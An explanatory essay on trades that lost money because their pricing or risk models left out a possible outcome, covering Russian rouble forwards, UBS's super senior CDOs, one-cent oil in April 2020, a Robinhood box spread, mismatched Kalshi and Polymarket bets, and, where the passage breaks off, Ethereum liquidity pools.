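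In June 1999 Russia's Supreme Arbitrazh Court, its highest commercial court, identified two kinds of contract that might deserve protection: those that required a real transfer, for example of currency, and those made in the course of business, such as insurance against a risk. A non-deliverable forward fails the first test by design, though one used to hedge GKOs might have passed the second. In the example, a deliverable forward would have been worth the same $8 million to the fund, so its model would have given no reason to choose one kind over the other.

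Private arbitration tribunals were more sympathetic to creditors and sometimes ruled for them. But only state courts could enforce these rulings, and Gutbrod reports that they regularly refused, saying the rulings conflicted with Russian law or public policy.

He also warns about *netting*, the practice of combining all the contracts between two parties into one sum. Suppose a failed bank owes a fund $10 million on one forward and the fund owes the bank $4 million on another. With netting, the fund claims $6 million. Russian courts tended to disallow netting in a bankruptcy, so the fund might have to pay its $4 million in full and then claim the $10 million alongside the other creditors.

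Courts later applied similar reasoning to interest rate swaps. Allen & Overy's *Derivatives in Russia further troubling developments* describes a case in which the courts held that neither side owed anything until the next floating rate was known, and therefore let one party, Hermitage, end the swap on its own.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The official inquiry into the collapse of the US hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is evidence against a popular account that Russian banks caused it by defaulting on the fund's rouble hedges. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that about 80% of LTCM's balance-sheet positions were in the government bonds of the United States and six other rich countries. The balance sheet leaves out many derivatives, but according to the report, LTCM's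 private derivatives were mainly on interest rates and shares, and the fund used the currency markets to support its other trades and made little attempt to profit from exchange rates.

LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August 1998, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital. According to the Working Group, LTCM lost money because investors responded to Russia's default by selling risky and hard-to-trade assets around the world and buying safe ones, which widened price gaps that the fund had bet would narrow. The fund held more than $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, and 14 firms took it over in September. Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* likewise reports that LTCM had no major exposure to Russia and suffered when banks and funds sold other holdings to cover their Russian losses. Newspapers in September 1998 listed defaulted rouble hedges among LTCM's losses, though, so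 it probably lost some money that way.

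## Two positions whose models left out the loss: UBS in 2007 and oil at one cent in 2020

The banks that signed swaps with councils and the funds that bought GKOs lost money because a counterparty did not pay. In two later cases, traders were wrong about how far a price could fall. By mid-2007 the Swiss bank UBS held $50 billion of mortgage securities that its risk measures treated as almost riskless, and within a year it had written them down by $21.7 billion. On 20 April 2020 some amateur traders bought US crude oil at one cent a barrel, believing they could lose at most one cent a barrel, but the price settled that afternoon at minus $37.63.

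### How a super senior slice can fail

A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a vehicle that buys a pool of loans or bonds with money raised by selling its own securities in ranked slices. Losses on the pool fall on the lowest slice until it is wiped out, then on the next one up. The *super senior* slice ranks highest, above even the other slices with the top credit rating of AAA.

UBS's CDOs mostly held bonds backed by US *subprime* mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Such a bond can itself be a slice of a mortgage pool. Suppose a CDO owns 100 of these bonds, each tied to a different pool. Each bond loses nothing until its mortgages have lost 10% of their value, and is worthless once they have lost 13%. The super senior slice is the top 60% of the CDO, so it loses nothing until the bonds have lost 40% of their combined value. If all the mortgage pools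 do equally badly, the losses are as follows:

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the CDO's bonds | Loss on the super senior slice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 33% | 0% |
| 12% | 67% | 44% |
| 13% | 100% | 100% |

The slice goes from no loss to total loss while mortgage losses rise by less than two percentage points. If only 20 of the 100 pools do badly, the super senior holder loses nothing. The holder's safety therefore depends on house prices not falling, and borrowers not defaulting, in different parts of the country at the same time.

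The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a summary of the regulator's investigation, is the best public account of what UBS did with these slices. It points out that an AAA rating on a super senior slice did not mean the same thing as one on a government or corporate bond, because the slices underneath could disappear quickly in a falling market. UBS's risk assessments did not account for this before August 2007, and the rating agencies had not allowed for it either.

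### Why UBS kept them

UBS's CDO desk put CDOs together and sold the slices to investors. Buyers thought the super senior slices were virtually riskless, so these paid very little interest and were hard to sell. The desk kept them and looked for more. According to UBS's report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, the bank had bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion in super senior slices from third parties.

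The attraction was a *carry trade*, borrowing at a low rate to hold something that pays a higher one. UBS had a strong credit rating and could borrow cheaply. Until the summer of 2007 it lent the money to all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they planned to buy. Suppose the desk borrows $1 billion at 5.2%, buys a super senior slice that pays 5.4%, and spends 0.1% on protection against losses. It earns the remaining 0.1%, or $1 million a year. A profit that thin is worth having only on a huge position, and on $50 billion it comes to $50 million a year.

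On its largest group of super seniors, UBS bought protection against losses up to 2% to 4% of the position's value, and sometimes more. On a $1 billion slice, 2% to 4% is the first $20 million to $40 million of losses, and UBS bears the rest. In the table's third row, the slice loses $440 million, of which the protection pays at most $40 million.

The desk nonetheless "considered the position as fully hedged", according to UBS's report. Its statistical analysis of past prices had indicated that the protection would cover any loss. Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS* adds that the analysis used five years of data in which such securities had barely moved. Five calm years are weak evidence about a loss that might occur once in several decades.

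UBS insured some other slices with specialist bond insurers, and overlooked the wrong-way risk that these insurers would weaken as the slices lost value.

### What value-at-risk showed

UBS measured the market risk of these holdings mainly with stress tests and *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a position should exceed only on a small, stated fraction of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one day in 100. For a loss *L*, it is the smallest amount *v* for which

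P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1%.

A common way to estimate VaR is to apply past price changes to today's position. A five-year record has about 1,250 trading days, so the 99% figure is roughly the thirteenth-worst loss in that record. If the record contains no bad days, the VaR estimate is tiny.

Even with perfect data, VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. A position that breaks even on 99.5% of days and loses $1 billion on the other 0.5% has a 99% VaR of zero, because the loss is rarer than one day in 100.

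UBS regarded its hedged super seniors as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to total VaR, so its main internal risk reports left them out. Senior managers saw mortgage positions only after hedges were subtracted, and the bank treated a position with 2% to 4% protection as fully hedged. The holdings also had excellent ratings, so banking rules required UBS to hold little capital against them. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of such positions. A limit might have stopped the growth whatever the risk measures showed.

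Stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a bad market, should have caught the problem, but UBS also based their scenarios on historical statistics and had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. It had little usable data on the mortgages themselves, such as the year lenders had made them. Its traders also believed they could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice.

### Bonuses and warnings

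Euromoney considered the last page of UBS's 42-page report the most important because it dealt with pay. Bonuses depended on the profit the bank recorded on the first day of a trade, with "no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings". In the example above, a desk that expected to earn $1 million a year for five years might record most of the $5 million immediately. The traders' bonuses would reflect that profit long before anyone knew whether the slice was sound.

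The Swiss Federal Banking Commission looked for evidence that the traders knew the danger and took the money anyway, and found none. The people responsible seem to have believed the hedges worked, since they were still adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007. Their pay gave them little reason to question that belief.

Several people at UBS came close to identifying the problem. Its internal auditors, while analysing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund, told a risk committee that the slices beneath a super senior could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a deeper study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's own research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" Some competitors had started to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006.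 UBS's senior managers had discussed limiting the growth of its balance sheet since 2005, but a committee rejected hard limits as late as March 2007.

None of these warnings was a forecast that super seniors would fail. Even the research analysts, who were the most pessimistic about subprime mortgages, did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

By the middle of 2008 UBS had written down a total of $42.8 billion. The $21.7 billion write-down on super seniors was about 43 cents per dollar of the $50 billion holding, and earning it back at the rate in the carry example would take more than 400 years. Protection against the first 4% of losses on the entire holding would have paid $2 billion. A write-down lowers an asset's value in the accounts, so it may differ from the cash the holder finally loses. But UBS had bought the slices with borrowed money and could not simply ignore their price until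 the mortgages matured.

The commission accepted that nobody could have foreseen how fast the crisis would spread. It still held that UBS had broken the legal requirement of proper business conduct, because the bank had neither assessed the risk correctly nor limited it.

### How oil came to cost less than nothing

A *futures contract* is an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something on a future date at a price fixed now. The main US oil contract covers 1,000 barrels of a grade called West Texas Intermediate (WTI) and trades on the New York Mercantile Exchange, part of the CME Group. Anyone who still holds a bought contract when it expires must take delivery of the oil at Cushing, a storage and pipeline hub in Oklahoma. Most traders sell before then. Only about 1% of contracts end in delivery, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Low liquidity and limited available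 storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020).

By April 2020, the pandemic had cut demand for fuel faster than producers could cut output, and the surplus was going into tanks. The tanks at Cushing were 76% full on 17 April, not completely full as popular accounts say, but other firms may already have leased or reserved much of the empty space. A trader with no tank would have had to pay a lot for one.

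The contract for May delivery was due to expire on Tuesday 21 April. When trading for Monday 20 April began, 108,593 contracts were still open, covering more oil than Cushing's 76 million barrels of working capacity could have held even if every tank had been empty. Most holders did not want the oil and needed to sell their contracts. Too few people wanted to buy, so some holders paid others to take the contracts, which is what a negative price means.

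The contract opened that day at $17.73, according to *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The price fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m. in New York and reached a low of minus $40.32 at 2:29. The official settlement price, which the exchange calculated from trades in the last two minutes before 2:30, was minus $37.63. The contract expired the next day at $10.01.

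The shortage of storage explains how the price could be negative, but does little to explain why it fell by $55 in a day and then recovered. A CFTC commissioner complained that the agency's staff had failed to find the cause (Berkovitz, 2020, *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*).

### Buying at one cent

A buyer at one cent agreed to pay $10 for 1,000 barrels. If the price could not go below zero, the buyer could lose only that $10. At the settlement price the loss was

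($0.01 + $37.63) × 1,000 = $37,640.

The belief in a floor at zero probably came from shares. A shareholder can walk away from a bankrupt company without owing anything more, so a share is never worth less than zero. But a futures contract carries an obligation, which the holder may have to pay to get rid of. Buyers could also have found precedents from 2019, when natural gas in west Texas and electricity in Europe both traded below zero as supply exceeded what pipelines or customers could take.

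The price was also evidence that the model left out a risk. In a model with a floor at zero, buying at zero is an arbitrage, because the price can rise but not fall. Thousands of professional oil traders could see the same price, yet very few wanted the contract. A buyer who trusted the no-arbitrage principle would have inferred that the price could fall below zero, even without knowing anything about Cushing.

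In *Inside the Biggest Oil Meltdown in History*, Goodman interviewed the retired oil trader Andy Hall, who had watched prices that afternoon. Hall was sure that many people had bought at zero because they thought they had nothing to lose.

Bloomberg News' *Oil crash busted a broker's computers and inflicted huge losses* (2020) describes one of those who thought they couldn't lose, Syed Shah, a 30-year-old day trader near Toronto. Shah usually traded shares and currencies, and had $77,000 in his account at the US broker Interactive Brokers. Early that afternoon he bought 26 oil contracts at prices from $3.30 down to 50 cents. He then tried to place an order at a negative price, but the broker's system rejected it, which strengthened his belief that oil could not go below zero. At 2:11 p.m. he bought 212 more contracts at one cent each.

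The true price at that moment was about minus $3.70. At midnight Shah learned that he owed the broker $9 million, about $8 million of it from the one-cent contracts.

### The broker's software

According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2021), the part of Interactive Brokers' system that distributed prices treated negative ones as errors and discarded them. Customers therefore saw no price below zero, and once the market was negative they could not enter orders to sell what they held. The broker normally closes a customer's positions automatically when the account runs short of margin, but this safeguard also failed because it relied on the same prices and overstated what the accounts were worth.

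The margin rule for new purchases made the losses larger. Interactive Brokers normally required $8,462.50 for each contract of this type, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's current value, so the margin fell toward zero with the price. Shah had to put up only $30 a contract for his last purchase. Bloomberg News reported that a similar trade at the Intercontinental Exchange, a rival of CME, would have required $6,930 a contract. At that rate, his $77,000 would have supported 11 contracts instead of the 238 he held at the end of the day.

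The broker's customers held contracts that settled in cash at whatever price the deliverable contract reached that Monday. They did not need storage in Cushing, but the shortage of it still determined what they owed, and they could not wait for the price to recover on Tuesday.

Thomas Peterffy, the broker's founder and chairman, admitted the mistake but said five days had not been long enough to prepare. He was counting from 15 April, when the exchange invited firms to test their systems with negative prices. Notices on 3 and 8 April had already warned that such prices were possible. The CFTC found that Interactive Brokers knew prices could go negative and had failed to supervise its systems diligently. In September 2021 it imposed a $1.75 million penalty and ordered restitution of $82.57 million, which the broker had by then paid to 272 customers.

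The compensation covered the part of each loss caused by the price falling below zero, for customers who had been logged in while it was negative. A qualifying customer who had bought at one cent therefore lost $10 a contract, the amount they had expected to risk.

### Impossible and underrated outcomes

Many standard pricing models contain the same assumption as the broker's software. In a *lognormal* model, the future price *F*ₜ is today's price *F*₀ multiplied by a random factor:

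*F*ₜ = *F*₀ × eˣ,

where *X* follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. However negative *X* is, eˣ is above zero, so *F*ₜ is too. Assuming wilder price swings doesn't help. It makes a price of one cent more likely, but the probability of a price below zero stays at nothing.

The exchange used models of this family to value options on oil futures. Their formulas take the logarithm of the oil price, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so they cannot produce an option value when the price is below zero. The alternative is the *Bachelier* model, which adds the random change instead of multiplying by it:

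*F*ₜ = *F*₀ + *X*.

CME Clearing (2020), the exchange's clearing house, announced in an advisory of 8 April 2020 that it had a tested plan for negative prices. It might switch its options pricing to the Bachelier model if any month's oil contract settled between $8 and $11, and would switch the next trading day if one settled below $8. On Friday 17 April the May contract closed at $18.27, well above both thresholds. On Monday it fell past both and below zero in a single session. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) put the new model into effect on Wednesday 22 April and also allowed options with negative exercise prices.

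Under the plan, the exchange at least had a working replacement ready. The Bachelier model allows prices to go negative, but its user still has to decide how large a typical price change is. The table starts from Friday's close of $18.27 and uses invented standard deviations, which measure the typical change by settlement.

| Model | Chance of a price below zero | Chance of minus $37.63 or lower |
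|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, any standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Bachelier, standard deviation $10 | 3.4% | about 1 in 90 million |
| Bachelier, standard deviation $20 | 18% | about 1 in 400 |

A trader who used the middle row would have made the same kind of mistake as UBS, which treated the loss as too unlikely to matter. UBS's models could represent a large fall in the value of super seniors. The bank had discarded harsher assumptions that might have predicted one, and it could have restored them in an afternoon. Bad news could also have corrected its estimate, because evidence can turn a small probability into a large one.

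Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Interactive Brokers' software behaved much like this on 20 April, when it received genuine negative prices from the market and discarded them as errors.

The two mistakes call for different checks. For a position like UBS's, a trader can ask how large a loss would be ruinous, what probability the model assigns to it and how many years of data that probability is based on. For one-cent oil, the answers to these questions would have been reassuring. An AI agent could have run a million lognormal simulations of the May contract without finding one in which the buyer lost more than a cent, and a test order at a negative price would have failed, as Shah's did. To find the risk, the agent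 would have had to look outside the model, at the contract's requirement to take delivery or at the exchange's notices.

CME went back to its earlier option models on 31 August 2020, according to CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020).

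## Two trades whose halves settled by different rules: an options box in 2019 and pairs of prediction-market bets

The buyers of one-cent oil were wrong about how far a price could fall. A trade can also fail while every price stays within the range the trader allowed for, if its legs settle at different times or under different rules. In January 2019 a Robinhood customer with about $5,000 sold sets of four options that would have cancelled out at expiry. Some buyers exercised their options early, and the customer lost more than $57,000. In February 2026 the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether Iran's supreme leader would leave office. When he died, Polymarket treated the answer as "yes", worth $1 a contract, while Kalshi paid about two cents on its contract with the nearest deadline.

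### Four options that make a loan

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, called the *strike*. Using that right is called *exercising* the option, and the seller must then deliver the shares if it was a call or buy them if it was a put. Holders can exercise *American* options on any trading day up to expiry, but *European* options only at expiry. In the United States, options on single shares are American and many options on share indices are European.

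A *box spread* uses four options on the same share with the same expiry date. To buy a box with strikes of $50 and $60, a trader buys a $50 call and a $60 put, and sells a $60 call and a $50 put. At expiry the four are worth the following amounts per share:

| Share price | $50 call, bought | $60 call, sold | $60 put, bought | $50 put, sold | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | $0 | +$20 | −$10 | $10 |
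| $55 | +$5 | $0 | +$5 | $0 | $10 |
| $75 | +$25 | −$15 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

The box is worth $10 a share, the difference between the strikes, at any share price. Each option covers 100 shares, so one box pays $1,000.

A buyer who pays now for a fixed sum later is making a loan. *Why Robinhood Banned Box Spreads*, an explainer on option pricing, uses the example of a trader who buys this box for $9.50 a share a year before expiry. The buyer lends $950 and gets back $1,000, which is interest of 5.26%. The seller holds the opposite four positions and has borrowed $950 at the same rate. With strikes *K*₁ and *K*₂ and an interest rate *r* for the period, the no-arbitrage price of a box is

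(*K*₂ − *K*₁) / (1 + *r*) = $10 / 1.0526 = $9.50.

Suppose somebody offers $10.50 for the box. The seller would receive $1,050 today and owe $1,000 in a year. That trade doesn't lose money at any share price in the table, but the table covers only the last day.

### The Robinhood customer

The customer, who posted on Reddit's Wall Street Bets forum as 1R0NYMAN, told doubters, "I have no money at risk". A forum moderator pleaded with readers not to copy the trade. Robinhood's systems apparently also treated the trade as risk-free. According to *Why Robinhood Banned Box Spreads*, they in effect lent the customer at least $250,000 against $5,000 of collateral, then showed a profit and let the customer withdraw $10,000.

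The boxes consisted of American options. According to the blog Options Trading IQ, holders exercised 283 of the options the customer had sold, and the final loss was about $58,000, more than 11 times the original $5,000. Since the customer had already withdrawn $10,000, Robinhood bore most of the loss unless the customer later repaid it.

To see how an exercise breaks the box, suppose a trader has sold the $50 and $60 box for $950, and the share is at $40 with most of the year left. That means the trader has sold the $50 call and the $60 put, and owns the $60 call and the $50 put.

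1. The holder of the $60 put exercises it. The trader must pay $6,000 for 100 shares that are worth $4,000.
2. The trader exercises the $50 put and sells the shares for $5,000. The two puts have now cost $1,000, the whole amount due on the box, months early.
3. The two calls are still open. If the share ends the year above $60, they cost the trader another $1,000.

The trader has then paid $2,000 on a loan of $950. This can't happen when all four options run to expiry, because the share has only one price that day. The seller loses money only on the puts if that price is low, and only on the calls if it is high. With early exercise, the puts can settle on a day when the share price is low and the calls on a later day when it is high.

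The trader could remove the second danger by buying back the calls right after the exercise. If that cost $250, the total loss would be $1,000 + $250 − $950 = $300, or $3 a share. A loss of $2 a share on 283 options comes to $56,600, close to what the Robinhood customer lost.

A small account may not be able to do this in an orderly way. Robinhood's *Expiration, exercise, and assignment* explains that the broker learns of an exercise only after the market has closed, so it cannot use the customer's matching option until the next trading day at the earliest. At a strike of $60, 283 exercised puts would require the customer to buy $1.7 million of shares. An account holding $5,000 would then be far short of margin, and the broker may sell the remaining positions at whatever prices it can get. In 2019 Robinhood liquidated the customer's account.

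Holders have ordinary reasons to exercise early. The holder of a $60 put on a share that has collapsed can collect $6,000 now and earn interest on it, about $300 a year at 5%. The holder of a call may want to own the share before it pays a dividend. Robinhood's *Advanced options strategies (Level 3)* adds that a holder may exercise when doing so would bring in more than selling the option, which is more likely when few people trade it.

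The buyer of an American box may pay more than $10 for it because these choices are worth money. The extra 50 cents in the $10.50 offer pays the seller for giving the buyer those choices. A seller whose model covers only the expiry date will mistake it for free money.

### The same box on an index

Options on the S&P 500 index of large US companies are mostly European and settle in cash. Suppose a trader sells a box on them with strikes of 5,000 and 6,000 for $95,000. Each index point is worth $100, so the trader owes $100,000 at expiry. Nobody can demand it sooner. The rate is again 5.26%. Cboe, the exchange that lists these options, argues in *Why Consider Box Spreads as an Alternative Borrowing & Lending Strategy?* that selling a box often costs less than a broker's margin loan. Cboe earns fees when people trade, but the box is cheaper whenever its implied rate is lower than the broker's.

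The loan still requires collateral, and Cboe's *SPX Box Spreads* warns that standard US margin rules can tie up a lot of it. The trader must also check that all four options use the same closing figure. Robinhood's guide notes that some index options settle on a morning value of the index and others on an evening value. A box that mixed them would be exposed to any move in the index between those times.

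The two boxes have the same four legs and the same table, so an agent would have to look up when the holders may exercise their options to tell which box is a loan and which is a trap.

Soon after the loss, Robinhood stopped customers from trading boxes. It said people often mistake them for arbitrage and that they have "hidden risks that could lead to losing much more money than expected". Options Trading IQ attributes the ban to criticism of Robinhood for letting a small account take on such large risks. Both explanations are plausible. A limit on how much the customer could borrow would also have prevented most of the damage, and many options agents still lack such limits.

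### Two bets for less than a dollar

On a prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents for "yes" suggests traders put the chance at about 40%. Kalshi is a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, the agency that investigated the oil crash. Polymarket's main site is international and outside the CFTC's control. Each venue writes its own rules and settles its own contracts. Kalshi has a committee for settling contracts. On Polymarket, a proposed result stands unless someone challenges it within two hours.

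Suppose "yes" costs 40 cents on Kalshi and "no" on what seems to be the same event costs 55 cents on Polymarket. A trader who buys both pays 95 cents.

| Kalshi's result | Polymarket's result | The pair pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 | +$0.05 |
| No | No | $1 | +$0.05 |
| Yes | No | $2 | +$1.05 |
| No | Yes | $0 | −$0.95 |

The trader's model contains only the first two rows, in which the profit is $1 minus the two prices and any fees. Fees can use up much of it. Quantcha's *My latest complaint about France* describes fees that are highest for contracts priced at 50 cents and shrink towards zero at either end, in line with the formula

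fee = rate × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the price. The rate is 7% on Kalshi and 3% on Polymarket's sports contracts. At those rates the pair above would cost 2.4 cents in fees, about half of the 5-cent gap. In Quantcha's own example, from the 2026 football World Cup, the gap was 0.8 cents and the fees were 1.5 cents.

The last two rows of the table become possible when the venues' rules differ, and searching for a cheap pair tends to lead traders to the last row. Suppose Kalshi's rule is stricter, so fewer events count as "yes" there and its "yes" should cost less. A program looking for the cheapest pair will buy "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket, and it will lose both bets if an event satisfies only Polymarket's looser rule.

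The blockchain company Monad describes contracts on government holdings of bitcoin. "Yes" stood at 37% on Kalshi, which required confirmation from the White House or the New York Times, and at 51% on Polymarket, which accepted other proof. Ignoring fees, buying "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket would have cost 37 + 49 = 86 cents. At least part of the apparent 14-cent profit was compensation for the risk that Polymarket would settle "yes" while Kalshi, under its stricter rule, settled "no", so that both bets lost.

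### The supreme leader's death

Kalshi listed "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" in January 2026, with several deadlines. Khamenei was 86, so death was an obvious way for him to leave office. But the rules said that if he left solely because he died, Kalshi would decide the payouts "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)". WYSU (2026) reported Kalshi's reason, which was that US law prohibits markets on which people can profit from a death. Polymarket's international site had no such exception.

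US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. According to O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem*, Kalshi settled at the last price before the first strike, which was just under 2 cents for the contract that expired that night. Polymarket resolved to "yes".

In mid-February, Kalshi's "yes" contract for that deadline had cost 6 cents, according to Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?*. Suppose a trader bought 10,000 of them and 10,000 Polymarket "no" contracts at, say, 91 cents. The pairs would have cost $9,700 and seemed certain to pay $10,000.

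| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pairs | $9,700 | $9,700 |
| Kalshi and Polymarket pay | $10,000 | about $200 |
| Result | +$300 | about −$9,500 |

Earning back that loss would take more than 30 successful trades of the same size. The loss would have been smaller on Kalshi contracts with later deadlines, because their last prices were higher. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives a settlement price of 39.5 cents, probably for one of these contracts.

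The opposite pair would have doubled a trader's money. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* puts the final prices before the strikes at about 2% on Kalshi and 1% on Polymarket. At those prices, "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi cost 99 cents together and would have paid $1.98. A trader who bought that pair expecting a riskless profit of one cent would have made 99 cents, but only by luck.

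The death clause was on the contract's page, though not in its title. A careful reader could have seen that the legs might not match, but not what Kalshi would pay, because the rules let Kalshi set aside the last price if it considered that price unfair. Kalshi's first clarification, issued on the day of the strikes, referred to the last price before *confirmed* reports of the death, and Kalshi advertised that the odds had reached 68% while the reports were still unconfirmed. O'Boyle points out that following this wording would in effect have paid people for the death. Kalshi issued a second clarification and finally used the price from before the strikes.

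Kalshi refunded all fees and reimbursed customers who had bought after the first strike, at a cost of $2.2 million. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promised that no user would lose a dollar on the market. Under his terms, however, a customer who had paid 6 cents in mid-February would get back about 2 cents, and Kalshi's refunds would not cover losses on Polymarket. On 2 March Kalshi filed a rulebook amendment with the CFTC explaining how it settles a contract when its subject dies, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

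Polymarket's result was simpler, but not immediate. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March that the site had still not paid either side of the 28 February contract because traders, who had wagered more than $115 million on it, were disputing the timeline of the attack. A trader who had borrowed to buy the pair would have been paying interest in the meantime.

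### Rules that nobody could read in advance

Three weeks earlier, Kalshi and Polymarket had split over whether the rapper Cardi B performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and may have been singing along. Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing as a performance but excluded "just dancing in the background", according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Kalshi called the case ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 for "no". Cohen (2026) reports in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* that Polymarket resolved its contract to "yes" and some users disputed the result.

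A trader who bought Kalshi's "yes" at 26 cents and Polymarket's "no" at 70 cents would have paid 96 cents and got back 26. By reading the rules, a trader could have spotted the risk of a mismatch over Khamenei's death, but with this pair could have learned at most that "performance" was vague and that Kalshi had a fallback rule for unclear cases.

Such cases are rare among prediction markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Comparing disputed markets with similar undisputed ones, it found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules raised the odds of a dispute by 23%. Reading difficulty is still a poor warning sign, because an increase of that size raises a 0.31% chance to only about 0.38%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) gave language models the rules of equal numbers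 of disputed and undisputed Polymarket events and also found only weak signals of which ones users would dispute.

Neither study measures the risk of a paired bet directly. Two venues can settle differently without any dispute if each correctly applies its own rule. The risk is also likely to be above average where prices differ, because different rules are one reason prices differ.

An agent that wants to trade such pairs must first decide which contracts match. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to do this for more than 100,000 events on ten venues. The models compared deadlines, sources and exceptions as well as titles, and fewer than 2% of the matches they accepted in testing were wrong. Gebele and Matthes also checked matched contracts against the available results and found one mismatch. Kalshi's contract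 on New York's highest temperature used the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used the one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the software and a human checker had missed the difference.

The 2024 US presidential election was a larger example. Polymarket's contract depended on the television networks calling the race, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Before election night, the venues' prices differed by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7. Both contracts settled the same way that year, but a trader holding both had to wait until January for Kalshi to pay.

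### What the trades have earned

Gebele and Matthes found that even among the most heavily traded matched pairs, prices typically differed by 2% to 4% after costs. They simulated a trader who, from 2022, always bought the matched pair with the highest yield and held it until it settled. The trader made 1,218% in 800 days from only 15 trades. If each trade used the whole balance, that is about 19% a trade, and a single pair that settled the wrong way could have wiped out everything. The simulation assumed that the trader could legally use every venue. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the study, so today's costs would be higher.

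Estimates of actual profits come from trades within Polymarket. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo (2025) looked for arbitrage in single markets and between related ones, and estimated that traders earned about $40 million from it in the year to April 2025. Polymarket settles every leg of these trades, so there is no risk of two venues reaching different answers, but related markets on the site can still have different rules.

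Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) give a much smaller estimate of $1.12 million in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*. They examined events in which exactly one of several outcomes can win, and counted only trades whose steps they could reconstruct from transaction records. The two estimates cover different trades and use different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

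Trades that used Polymarket's conversion tool earned $1.086 million, about 97% of the smaller figure, while buying a complete set and holding it to settlement earned $32,000. The tool immediately exchanges a group of contracts for cash and a contract that together pay the same. Suppose an election has three candidates, A, B and C. A "no" on A and a "no" on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash and a "yes" on C. If the two "no" contracts cost $1.25 and a "yes" on C sells for 30 cents, a trader can buy the "no" contracts, convert them and sell the "yes" for a profit of 5 cents without waiting for the election.

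No such tool exists between Kalshi and Polymarket, so a trader has to hold a cross-venue pair until both bets settle or sell them at market prices. Holding them ties up the trader's money for weeks or months, during which any difference in the rules could affect the payout.

Software probably does most of the trading that uses Polymarket's tool. Gebele and colleagues counted purchases only if they came within about ten seconds of the conversion, and few people could buy several contracts and convert them by hand that fast. It is harder to estimate how much cross-venue trading is automated, but language models do trade on both venues. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test with real money, one group of models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March 2026. Those losses came from general trading, not arbitrage.

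## Trading bots lured by planted profits on Ethereum

In April 2023, two brothers placed orders on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that, unlike the council swaps and the oil contract, were designed to catch particular traders. They expected other people's trading software to identify the orders as a riskless profit. It did, and its owners lost about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. US prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud, a jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025, and a judge acquitted them in November 2026.

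### Orders that everyone can see

A *blockchain* is a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum adds transactions to its record in batches called *blocks*, about one every 12 seconds. Most orders wait in a pool that anyone can read until they are added to a block, so the whole market can see a person's order to buy $20,000 of a token before it takes effect.

Many tokens trade through a *liquidity pool*, a program that holds a stock of dollars (in the form of dollar-backed tokens) and a stock of another token, and exchanges one for the other. A common pricing rule keeps the product of the two stocks constant:

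*D* × *T* = constant.

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a token costs about $1. A customer pays in $20,000. *D* rises to $120,000, *T* must fall to 83,333, and the customer receives 16,667 tokens at an average price of $1.20.

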